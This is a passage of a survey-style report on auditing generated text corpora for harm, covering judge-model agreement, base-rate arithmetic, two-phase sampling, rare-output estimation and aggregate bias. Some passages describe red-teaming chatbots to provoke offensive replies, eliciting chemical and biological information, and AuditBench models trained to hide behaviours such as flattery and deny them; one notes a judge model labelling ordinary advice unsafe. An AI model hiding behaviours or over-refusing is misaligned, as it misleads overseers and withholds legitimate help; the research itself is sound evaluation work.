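A judge model can follow a written definition of harm and take context into account better than a classifier that reacts to single words. Several recent tests suggest that these judges come close to human performance. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six people checked a judge's labels on 90 responses. The judge agreed with them 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent agreement among the six people. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compares two judge models with three people on 80 examples and finds that the judges agreed with the people slightly more often than the people agreed with one another. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports similar results for using GPT-5.4-mini to spot stereotypes.

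Harmful examples were much more common in these tests than they are likely to be in a generated corpus. *Chain of Risk* used a deliberately balanced sample, and the agreement figures in *EUDAIMONIA* imply that the rarer label made up about a third of the answers. A judge can do well on such a sample and still have a false-alarm rate of several per cent. If only one text in 1,000 were harmful, most of the texts that judge flagged would be harmless.

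Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They had six models judge about 350 answers written by GPT-4o-mini, some to requests involving violence, self-harm or crime and the rest to requests for financial advice and similar help. They also translated every answer into five languages and checked whether each judge gave the same verdict. The judges were fairly consistent on violence and other obvious harm, but much less consistent on advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other judges mostly disagreed.

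The study also shows that raw agreement can be misleading. One judge, Command-A, gave matching safety verdicts on translated advice 98.7 per cent of the time, but scored 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. It had labelled nearly everything safe, so its verdicts were almost certain to match. Similarly, two judges who each labelled a random 1 per cent of texts harmful would agree on about 98 per cent of the corpus.

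Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured their judges' consistency but not their accuracy, because they had no human labels to compare with. None of the judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, and better models may be more consistent. Still, a good result for one model is weak evidence about another. When Mendu and colleagues gave their GPT-4o prompt to other models, the share of toxic pages detected among the 491 web pages fell from 79 per cent with GPT-4o to 55 per cent with Gemini 2 Flash, 23 per cent with Gemma 2 and 3 per cent with a version of DeepSeek's R1. Anyone who changes the model behind a judge needs to check the judge against human labels again.

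### Disagreement among human readers

Human labels are an imperfect standard because people disagree about what is offensive. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.48 among the raters who assessed DeepMind's models and 0.56 among the students who labelled the dataset in *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025). *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) lists an alpha of 0.27 for a large toxicity dataset and 0.24 for a safety dataset, even though the safety dataset has 123 ratings per text. Mendu and colleagues' two experts, who had years of experience and refined their guidelines by discussing hard cases, agreed much more, with an alpha of 0.77.

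Collecting more ratings therefore doesn't make people agree, but it shows how divided they are. Some of the disagreement is between members of the group a text is about and outsiders. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated text about Asian people less toxic than Asian raters did, but rated text about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people more toxic than members of those groups did. A panel of four graduate students, the kind that checked two of the corpora for harm, can't represent all these views.

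The harm rate also depends on how an auditor combines the ratings. Suppose one reader in five would object to a borderline text. If three readers see it, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one objects, but only a 10 per cent chance that a majority does. A corpus with many such texts would have a much higher harm rate if one objection were enough to count a text as harmful than if a majority had to object. An auditor can't use a classifier to decide which rule is right, and a classifier trained on majority votes already follows the majority rule.

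### When harmful texts are rare

Suppose a screen detects 90 per cent of harmful texts and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless ones, which is better than any of the three that Mendu and colleagues tested. In a corpus of a million texts with a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 harmful texts and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 8 per cent of the 10,890 flagged texts would be harmful.

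| Harm rate | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Share of flagged texts that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The screen is equally accurate in every row. As harmful texts become rarer, there are fewer to flag, but the number of false alarms hardly changes. This probably partly explains why most high-scoring texts from DeepMind's cleaned-up models were harmless.

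The same arithmetic affects what a score means. Gehman and colleagues read a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, so they would be probabilities only in a corpus with that mix. For a corpus with harm rate p, a score s has to be converted:

odds that the text is harmful = s / (1 − s) × p / (1 − p)

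When p is 0.1 per cent, a score of 0.9 gives a probability of about 0.9 per cent, and even a score of 0.99 gives only 9 per cent.

If the aim is to clean a corpus, it may be acceptable that few of the flagged texts are harmful. Deleting all 10,890 flagged texts would remove about 1 per cent of the corpus and cut the number of harmful texts from 1,000 to 100. Generated text is easy to replace, so the loss matters mainly if the deleted texts are disproportionately about certain groups.

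For measuring the harm rate, false alarms are a much bigger problem, because the flagged share of 1.09 per cent is eleven times the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of treating a judge's labels as the truth, and builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. The simplest correction of this kind uses the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f:

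harm rate = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

In the example, this gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1 per cent, which is correct. But the answer depends heavily on f. If the auditor believes f is 0.9 per cent, the estimate doubles to 0.21 per cent, and at 1.1 per cent it falls below zero. Measuring f to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 texts known to be harmless, more than most auditors could check by hand.

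This casts doubt on the safety filter that discarded about 1 per cent of SODA conversations. If the filter wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations, nearly all those it discarded could have been harmless. The estimate that 1.6 per cent of GPT-2's unprompted texts were toxic has the same weakness.

In Minder and colleagues' audit, a classifier rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (severely harmful) and gave about 1 per cent of them a 5. When Claude Opus 4.6 rated 975 of these again, it confirmed only 2.7 per cent as severe and rated 61 per cent benign. Typical false alarms included domain registration records, source code and chemical safety sheets. The researchers could tolerate these errors because they had a model add a short moral reflection to each flagged page instead of deleting it, and a needless reflection does little damage.

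A language model did the second rating, so the 2.7 per cent could itself be wrong. The audit also covered only the 4.7 per cent of pages that scored 3 or more, and nobody rechecked the other 95.3 per cent. Its combined results suggest that about 0.04 per cent of all pages are both in the flagged group and truly severe. If someone had read 1,000 of the unchecked pages and found none severe, the upper bound for severe pages in that group would still have been nearly 0.3 per cent of all pages, about seven times the estimate for the flagged group.

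### Reading samples from both groups

An auditor can use a classifier to decide what people should read and still rely on the people for every label. The classifier scores the whole corpus and divides it into flagged and unflagged texts. Readers then label a random sample from each group, and the auditor weights the results by the size of the groups:

harm rate = (share flagged × harm rate in the flagged sample) + (share unflagged × harm rate in the unflagged sample)

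Statisticians call this two-phase sampling. Welbl and colleagues used a version of it in 2021, giving raters extra texts with high Perspective scores and then weighting the ratings to compensate. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes the general method for evaluating language models.

An inaccurate classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains, for a similar design, that the estimate is valid because the auditor samples at random within each group and weights the groups correctly. The auditor also doesn't need to know the classifier's false-alarm rate, because readers label false alarms in the flagged sample as harmless.

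The table shows the most likely results of applying the method to the corpus of a million texts from the earlier example. Readers label 1,000 texts from each group.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in the group | 10,890 | 989,110 |
| Harmful texts, unknown to the auditor | 900 | 100 |
| Texts read | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful texts found | 83 | 0 |
| Estimated harmful texts in the group | 904 | 0 |
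| Range at 95% confidence | 730 to 1,110 | 0 to 2,960 |

The total estimate of 904 is close to the true 1,000, but about 92 per cent of its variance comes from the unflagged texts. Each one that a reader labels stands for 989 others. About 90 per cent of the time, a sample of 1,000 would contain no harmful text, and the auditor would estimate that the classifier had missed none. Most other samples would contain exactly one, which would raise the total estimate to nearly 1,900.

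People should read some of the unflagged texts too, even though harmful texts are easier to find among the flagged ones. Reading all 10,890 flagged texts would not show how many harmful texts the classifier had missed. To estimate the total number of harmful texts most precisely, the auditor should make the number read from each group proportional to N × √(p × (1 − p)), where N is the size of the group and p its harm rate. With 2,000 texts to read, this means about 1,540 unflagged texts and 460 from the flagged group, which makes up only 1 per cent of the corpus.

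Splitting a sample of 2,000 texts equally between the two groups, rather than picking them at random from the whole corpus, cuts the standard error of the estimated number of harmful texts by more than half, from about 710 to 330. It also gives the auditor many real examples of harmful text, whereas a random sample would contain about two. However, it doesn't lower the upper bound, which is about 3,600 for a random sample with two harmful texts and about 4,070 for the equal split if both groups are at the top of their ranges.

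*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes an online platform that sets each item's chance of selection by its risk score, with higher scores giving a higher chance. The platform then weights each sampled item by the inverse of that chance, so an item with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts a thousand times. A language model labels the sampled items, so its mistakes carry over into the result. An auditor of a generated corpus might also sample texts with middling scores as a separate group, since a reasonable classifier will give such scores to many of the harmful texts it misses. The group of low-scoring texts would still be very large, so a single harmful text sampled from it would count for hundreds.

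A classifier that flagged about 1 per cent of ATOMIC10x would leave about 6.4 million triples unflagged. If people read 30,000 of those at random and found nothing harmful, they could be 95 per cent confident that the classifier had missed at most about 640 harmful triples.

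## Estimating outputs too rare to appear in a sample

A publisher who has screened every text in a corpus doesn't know what the model that generated it will write next. If the model produces one harmful text in a million, a test of 10,000 outputs has a 99 per cent chance of containing none, but a run as long as FinePhrase's would produce about 1,350. An auditor can search for prompts that make the model fail, or try to estimate how often it fails on the prompts it will receive.

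### Searching for failures

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to write test questions for another, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. They gave Gopher itself the start of a numbered list of "questions to ask someone" and collected half a million different questions. A classifier flagged 3.7 per cent of the chatbot's replies, 18,444 in all, as offensive, though only 2.3 per cent of the questions were offensive themselves.

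The researchers then trained the questioner to provoke offensive replies. The most aggressive version succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time, but it relied mainly on one weakness. The word "invisible" appeared in 78 per cent of its questions, as in what someone would do if they were invisible.

Newer tools test models in longer conversations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released one called Petri in October 2025. In Petri, an auditor model simulates users and software tools over many turns, and a judge model then scores the target model's behaviour. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests more realistic, so that models would be less likely to recognise them as tests.

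### Why a search does not give a rate

Perez and colleagues measured offensive reply rates of 3.7 per cent and over 40 per cent for the same chatbot. Each rate is correct for the set of questions used to measure it, but does not predict how often the chatbot would offend someone who asked for a recipe. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that an input that triggers a failure does not show how often the failure occurs.

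A search may find a failure too rare to come up in practice, or miss a common one because the auditors looked in the wrong place. *AuditBench* (2026) tests how well auditors can find hidden behaviours, using 56 models that researchers trained to have one, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. Auditors found the behaviour much more often with some methods of implanting it than with others, so a search that finds nothing may have been too weak.

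A test that finds no offensive replies is informative if its prompts are a random sample from a known source. If none of the half a million plain questions had led to an offensive reply, the upper bound on the rate of such replies to questions of that kind would have been about six in a million. The bound would not apply to other kinds of question.

Search matters less for a generator than for a public chatbot, because the researchers write the prompts and nobody is trying to break the model. It can still reveal harms an auditor hadn't thought of. For example, Perez and colleagues found that their chatbot gave out real hospital phone numbers as its own.

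*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise separates studying what rare outputs look like from estimating how probable they are, and describes the field as still in its infancy. Estimation has to deal with two kinds of chance, namely which prompt the generator uses and which tokens the program then draws. For a given prompt x, let e(x) be the probability that an output is harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. The two kinds of chance combine as follows:

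harm rate of a generator = average of e(x) over the prompts it uses

### Random inputs and single tokens

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied a simplified version of the problem. The models always chose the most likely token, so all the randomness came from the input. Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal digits, or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. For each kind, they estimated how often a particular token would come next.

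"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" ran three small models on about 4.3 billion inputs from each recipe for generating inputs, to measure how often each token actually appeared. It then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion to test the estimation methods. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs. Plain sampling with that many runs would find a token with a probability of one in ten million in only about one of every 150 attempts.

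Wu and Hilton tried two approaches, and both did better than plain sampling. Importance sampling draws more of the inputs that are likely to produce the token, then corrects for the bias this introduces. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and estimates the token's probability from the tail, so it can give an estimate even if the token never appears. Importance sampling was more accurate overall.

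Importance sampling fails if it can't find any input that produces the token. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same test and found that importance sampling estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens. The best extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. They argue that the choice of method should depend on which error is worse, since an underestimate can hide a real failure and an overestimate can waste auditors' time.

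This work tests estimation methods and doesn't measure harm. Wu and Hilton call single-token outputs unrealistic, because anyone worried about a particular token could filter it out. A condescending paragraph has no such token, so a person or a program has to judge it as a whole.

### Forecasting from the ten worst prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had a Claude model write prompts in ordinary language and tried to predict the highest elicitation probability in a large set of them from a much smaller one. They first convert each elicitation probability into a score:

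score = −ln(−ln e(x))

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets bigger. For a broad class of distributions, the highest score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts:

highest score among n prompts ≈ c + d × ln n

The researchers fit c and d to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. They ignore the other scores because typical prompts reveal little about extreme ones.

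Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 prompts. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (1 in 10⁶), and the worst prompt's probability is one in 100,000 (1 in 10⁵). As the number of prompts rises from 100 to 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a sixth, from 6 to 5. The straight line implies that it will shrink by another sixth with every further tenfold increase.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | As a power of ten |
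|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10^−6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10^−5 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 15,000 | 10^−4.17 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 3,000 | 10^−3.47 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 800 | 10^−2.89 |

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their pretrained versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the requests. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

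The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the remaining 28 per cent must have been off by at least 3,000-fold on average. The researchers warn that a line through only ten points depends heavily on which prompts were in the test set.

For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. This takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out the many other wordings in which the same information could appear. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers per request and searched each one for a keyword. The average error was only about 1.5-fold, though these probabilities were high enough to measure by plain sampling.

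The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. This is true of a bulk-generation pipeline that builds all its prompts in the same way, but doubtful for a public chatbot. ATOMIC10x used about 1.16 million inference prompts. Forecasting the worst of them from a sample of 1,000 would mean extrapolating about a thousandfold, roughly the limit of what Jones and colleagues tried.

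But the worst prompt matters less to a publisher than the total. Each ATOMIC10x prompt produced ten inferences, so a prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 800 would most likely have produced nothing harmful. A million prompts with a probability of only one in 100,000 each would together have produced about 100 harmful inferences. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across all prompts:

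chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − e(x_1)) × (1 − e(x_2)) × … × (1 − e(x_n))

The study found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. With 1,000 requests, its method had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Jones and colleagues avoided repeated sampling in most tests because it takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues sampled repeatedly on a large scale, then looked for a way to get the same numbers with less compute. They gave five instruction-tuned models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the models' training, and a judge model scored each answer.

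| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when asked once | Requests with at least one in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B looked equally safe when asked once but differed by ten percentage points after 10,000 answers. The comparison slightly mixes the effect of asking more times with the effect of how tokens were chosen, because the single answer always used the most likely tokens while the 10,000 were sampled at random.

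The right-hand column is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of the requests, even if every answer were harmless. The judge seems to have done better on Olmo's answers. Olmo's figure of 17.9 per cent implies at most about one false alarm in 50,000 answers, assuming that all requests were equally prone to them. The judge may have made more mistakes on the other models' answers.

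### How importance sampling works

To estimate such probabilities from fewer answers, Angell and colleagues sample from a variant of the model that is more prone to harmful output. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated e(x) = (1/k) × Σ_i [P_original(y_i) / P_variant(y_i)] × h(y_i)

Here y_1 to y_k are answers from the variant, and h is 1 if the judge classifies an answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. The fraction in brackets is the answer's weight. If the variant writes an answer 2,000 times as often as the original would, its weight is 1/2,000.

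Suppose the original model can give only two harmful answers to a prompt, A with a probability of 0.01 per cent and B with a probability of 0.002 per cent. The true elicitation probability is then 0.012 per cent. The table shows the expected result of drawing 100 answers from the variant.

| Answer | Probability in the original | Probability in the variant | Weight | Times drawn | Times drawn × weight |
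|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 20% | 0.0005 | 20 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 10 | 0.002 |
| Harmless answers | 99.988% | 70% | Not needed | 70 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.012. Dividing by the 100 answers gives the correct rate, 0.00012, or 0.012 per cent. If the sample happened to contain 25 of A and 8 of B instead, the estimate would be 0.014 per cent, which is still close. A sample of 100 answers from the original model would include no harmful answers about 99 per cent of the time.

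Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. If 500 answers from the original model were all harmless, that would show only that the probability of a harmful answer was below about 0.6 per cent.

The estimate is correct on average for any variant that can produce every harmful answer the original can, but a single estimate may still be badly wrong. Suppose the original model also gives a third harmful answer, C, 0.02 per cent of the time, while the variant gives it only 0.001 per cent of the time. The true elicitation probability is then 0.032 per cent. About 999 in 1,000 audits of 100 answers would miss C and give an estimate near 0.012 per cent. The other 1 in 1,000 would include C, which has a weight of 20, and give an estimate of about 20 per cent.

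This could easily happen with generated text. A variant that is more likely to insult people may be no more likely to give friendly but dangerous advice about storing rice, so its samples would mostly contain the wrong kind of harm.

Long texts make the weights less stable, because a text's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the original's probability were 5 per cent lower than the variant's at each token, the weight would be 0.77 after five tokens and about one in 100 million after 360. The method should therefore work better for five-word inferences than for texts as long as those in FinePhrase.

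Yang and colleagues also note that Angell and colleagues need some examples of the harmful behaviour to build their variant, and these can be hard to find if the behaviour is very rare. Yang and colleagues' own method doesn't need them. In tests on two small models, it estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. Among the events that were easiest to verify, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for those rarer than one in ten million. These events were simple enough to calculate or check independently, such as whether certain tokens appeared, so the results don't show that the method would work as well for offensive or harmful text.

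### Sensitivity to wording

Angell and colleagues used their more efficient estimates to study how much the wording of a request matters. They had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, which asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19 per cent with the worst rewording. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28 per cent.

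Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates the difference between the original requests and their worst rewordings, but plain sampling also found a large difference. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11 per cent of the original requests and 61 per cent of the worst rewordings.

An auditor therefore learns more from testing many prompts than from testing one thoroughly. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict, fairly accurately, how likely the rest were to include one above a given level of risk.

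### A test with harmless prompts

All these requests were harmful, so their rates don't apply to a corpus of cooking guides. Angell and colleagues also tested their method on 40 harmless questions, half of them likely to invite flattery and half likely to invite made-up facts. One asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. But the researchers chose leading questions because ordinary ones produce such answers too rarely for plain sampling to check the estimates.

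In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to a topic-constrained generator. They gave a tiny model trained on children's stories an innocent opening, in which a girl notices a strange old cabinet and tries to open it. A toxicity classifier rated about 13 of the 1,048,576 resulting stories as toxic, or roughly one in 80,000. Another opening, about a rhinoceros in a forest, led to a toxic story roughly once in 23,000 tries.

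These are real rates for innocuous, narrow prompts, but they cover only two openings and a model far weaker than those researchers use to build corpora. The rate also depends on the cut-off. When Liu and colleagues counted a story as toxic at a classifier score of 3 instead of 5, the rate for the rhinoceros opening rose from one in 23,000 to one in 3,500.

The cabinet story is a harder test for importance sampling than the harmful requests were. Liu and colleagues ran Angell and colleagues' method repeatedly, with a budget of 14,336 stories each time. About 45 per cent of the stories it sampled were toxic, and it rarely gave an estimate of zero, whereas plain sampling would have done so about 84 per cent of the time. But on this opening, the method was no more precise than plain sampling in estimating how often the original model wrote toxic stories. Its estimates had a standard deviation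 of 3.7 in 100,000, three times the true rate, compared with about 2.9 in 100,000 for plain sampling with the same budget.

Liu and colleagues propose a different method, which samples only from the original model. It starts many stories at once and pauses at intervals to copy those that seem more likely to turn toxic and drop some of the others. It adjusts each story's weight to keep the estimate correct on average. At its best, it was as precise as plain sampling that used about twice as many stories, which is a modest gain. The researchers tested a rival method against their own, so other tests might rank the two differently.

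Liu and colleagues' method had a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changed. With the cut-off lowered to 3, an auditor who reused the samples from Angell and colleagues' method would have underestimated the rate by 58 per cent, because those samples were concentrated on the most toxic stories. Most versions of Liu and colleagues' method were within about 2 per cent. An auditor who uses importance sampling should settle the definition of harm first, or be prepared to sample again.

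### Auditing a generator like the one behind ATOMIC10x

None of these researchers estimated a generator's overall harm rate across the prompts of a real corpus, though their methods could be adapted to do so. Angell and colleagues leave ordinary, harmless prompts to future work.

The auditor would first fix the model, the way the pipeline builds its prompts, and the sampling settings. The probabilities in the formula must be those the generator uses after any change of temperature or nucleus sampling. Nucleus sampling sets some tokens' probabilities to zero. If the auditor also applied it to the variant, it might cut tokens that the original keeps, and the estimate would miss every harmful text containing them. The auditor can avoid this by sampling from the variant without the cut.

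The auditor would then draw a new random prompt for every text, because elicitation probabilities vary so much between prompts that even 10,000 texts from ten prompts would reveal little about the rest. For a two-stage pipeline like ATOMIC10x's, it would be simplest to take the 165,000 generated events as given and audit only the inferences.

The judge's false alarms can still inflate the estimate, just as a classifier's can for a finished corpus. But importance sampling makes the judge easier for people to check, because many of the sampled texts are harmful (30 out of 100 in the example). People could read every flagged text, starting with those with the largest weights, where one mistake can change the whole result. They should also read some of the unflagged texts.

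Access to the model is often the main obstacle. Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, which companies rarely release for their strongest models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that some estimates are possible without the weights. They estimated how often GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models would use excessive computing resources, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their estimates apply to a range of prompts defined using another model, so an auditor would have to adapt the method to the prompts of a particular corpus.

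Someone who has already generated millions of texts may not need these methods. The 6.5 million triples of ATOMIC10x are a very large plain sample from their generator, except that duplicates and fragments were removed. At a harm rate of one in 100,000, they would include about 65 harmful triples, which auditors could look for with a classifier and human reading, without generating more text. Importance sampling is more useful before a large run, or when someone plans to reuse a generator to produce far more text than it has so far.

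## Bias that shows only across many texts

A corpus in which every text is acceptable can still be biased in who appears, in which roles and with what traits.

In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 stories about small companies, each with one manager and one assistant. No story contains an insult or unkind remark.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 250 | 750 |
| Assistants | 850 | 150 |
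| All characters | 1,100 | 900 |
| Characters whose looks the story describes | 220 (20%) | 45 (5%) |

Three-quarters of the managers in the stories are men, and the stories describe women's looks four times as often as men's. Counting the characters by gender would reveal neither difference, because the overall split is nearly balanced, at 55 per cent women. No single story is objectionable, so an editor can't fix the bias by deleting the bad ones. Rewriting some of the managers as women would even out the roles, but the stories might still mention women's looks more often.

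### Commonsense statements written by people

Mehrabi and colleagues used classifiers to measure overgeneralisation and disparity in ConceptNet and GenericsKB. Each group gets one overgeneralisation score for negative statements and a matching one for positive statements:

negative overgeneralisation = 100 × (negative statements about the group) / (all statements about the group)

They calculated disparity as the variance across groups, either in these scores or in the number of statements:

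disparity = average over groups of (value for the group − average value)²

The researchers searched for 329 groups defined by gender, religion, profession or origin, and found more than 100,000 statements about them in ConceptNet and about 30,000 in GenericsKB. One classifier scored sentiment (how positive or negative the wording is), and another scored regard (how well or badly the statement makes people think of the group). The researchers hid the group's name from both classifiers so that their own associations with it would not affect the scores.

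| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
| Statements marked positive or negative, by sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| Statements marked positive or negative, by regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
| Highest positive sentiment score for any group | About 30% | About 80% |
| Highest negative regard score for any group | About 17% | About 100% |
| Variance in the number of statements per group | 141,538 | 238,277 |

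The variances correspond to standard deviations of 376 statements in ConceptNet and 488 in GenericsKB. The average group has only about 310 statements in ConceptNet and 90 in GenericsKB, so a few groups account for much of each collection.

The percentages are rough. Among ConceptNet statements that people had also labelled, the regard classifier flagged about twice as many for prejudice as the people did, and the sentiment classifier flagged about half as many. Comparisons between groups are more reliable, as long as the classifiers make similar mistakes about every group.

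People wrote most of these statements, and their writing contained bias even though the subject was harmless. This is a reason to doubt that a harmless subject would keep bias out of text generated by a model trained on human writing.

Mehrabi and colleagues also tested COMeT, a version of an early GPT model trained further on ConceptNet to produce new statements of the same kind. They collected ten statements for each group and each of 34 relations, about 112,000 in all. When prompted for what "mexican" causes, the model produced "poverty". Its average negative regard score for religious groups was about 25 per cent, higher than the score of any single group in ConceptNet. The model may have exaggerated what it learned, but the comparison is not quite fair because the researchers prompted it equally often for every relation, including what each group causes, whereas ConceptNet has many more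 statements for some relations than for others.

Researchers removed every ConceptNet triple that a classifier had marked as positive or negative, then retrained the model. Human raters judged 3,000 statements from the original and retrained versions.

| | Trained on all of ConceptNet | Trained on filtered ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, by sentiment | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Neutral, by regard | 78.2% | 78.6% |
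| Neutral, by human raters | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Quality, by human raters | 55.8 | 49.9 |

Filtering made the statements somewhat more neutral, but it reduced quality slightly more than it improved neutrality. The filter removed favourable statements as well as hostile ones, so it probably discarded true ones, such as the statement that doctors help people. By the sentiment measure, more than a third of the new model's statements were still not neutral, even though its ConceptNet training data no longer contained any marked triples. The most likely source is the underlying GPT model, which had learned from ordinary text before it was trained on ConceptNet.

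### What open prompts produced in 2023

Researchers who generate a corpus can vary their prompts instead of filtering the results. In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write news articles in the style of the *New York Times* on 26 subjects. When the prompt named only the subject, a location classifier labelled 68.01 per cent of the articles as set in North America and 0.69 per cent as set in Africa.

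The researchers also labelled 100 articles from each set by hand and found that real *New York Times* articles leaned heavily towards North America too.

The skew also varied by subject, so an overall figure can obscure different biases in different parts of a corpus. Among articles about tennis, those generated with the simple prompt were set in Oceania more often than in North America, while the reverse was true of the real articles.

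The researchers' alternative prompts specified a randomly chosen subtopic, length, style and continent, so the locations were roughly even. A classifier trained on the resulting articles to recognise news subjects was also more accurate on real articles, at 81.3 per cent compared with 75.5 per cent for one trained on articles from simple prompts. On Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 53.5 to 63.3 per cent. Location alone can't explain these improvements, because the new prompts also varied subtopic, length and style. The prompts balanced only the attributes the researchers had thought to list, and an article set in Africa can still portray Africans badly.

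A study of stories from the same year shows how much roles can matter. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, collected 500,000 short stories from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. They used 100 prompts about school, work and relationships, none of which mentioned race or gender. Half of the prompts had no difference in power between the characters. The other half had a stronger and a weaker character, such as a star student who helps a struggling one. The researchers used two ratios:

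representation ratio = (group's share of characters) / (group's share of the US population)

subordination ratio = (group's share of weaker characters) / (group's share of stronger characters)

The researchers estimated race from first names, mainly using voter records from Florida, so the results describe the races American readers associate with those names. In stories without a power difference, White characters made up 71.0 to 84.1 per cent of the total, depending on the model and setting. Their median representation ratio was between 1.25 and 1.34, while medians for other groups ranged from 0.22 to 0.66.

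In stories with a power difference, characters from those other groups appeared much more often, but mostly in the weaker role. The table gives counts for some common names in the classroom stories.

| Name | No power difference | Star student | Struggling student | Struggling / star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
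| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |

The star-student prompts produced more characters named Maria and Juan, but nearly all the extra ones were struggling students. An auditor who counted only how often each name appears would miss this and conclude that the prompts had improved the representation of Latino characters.

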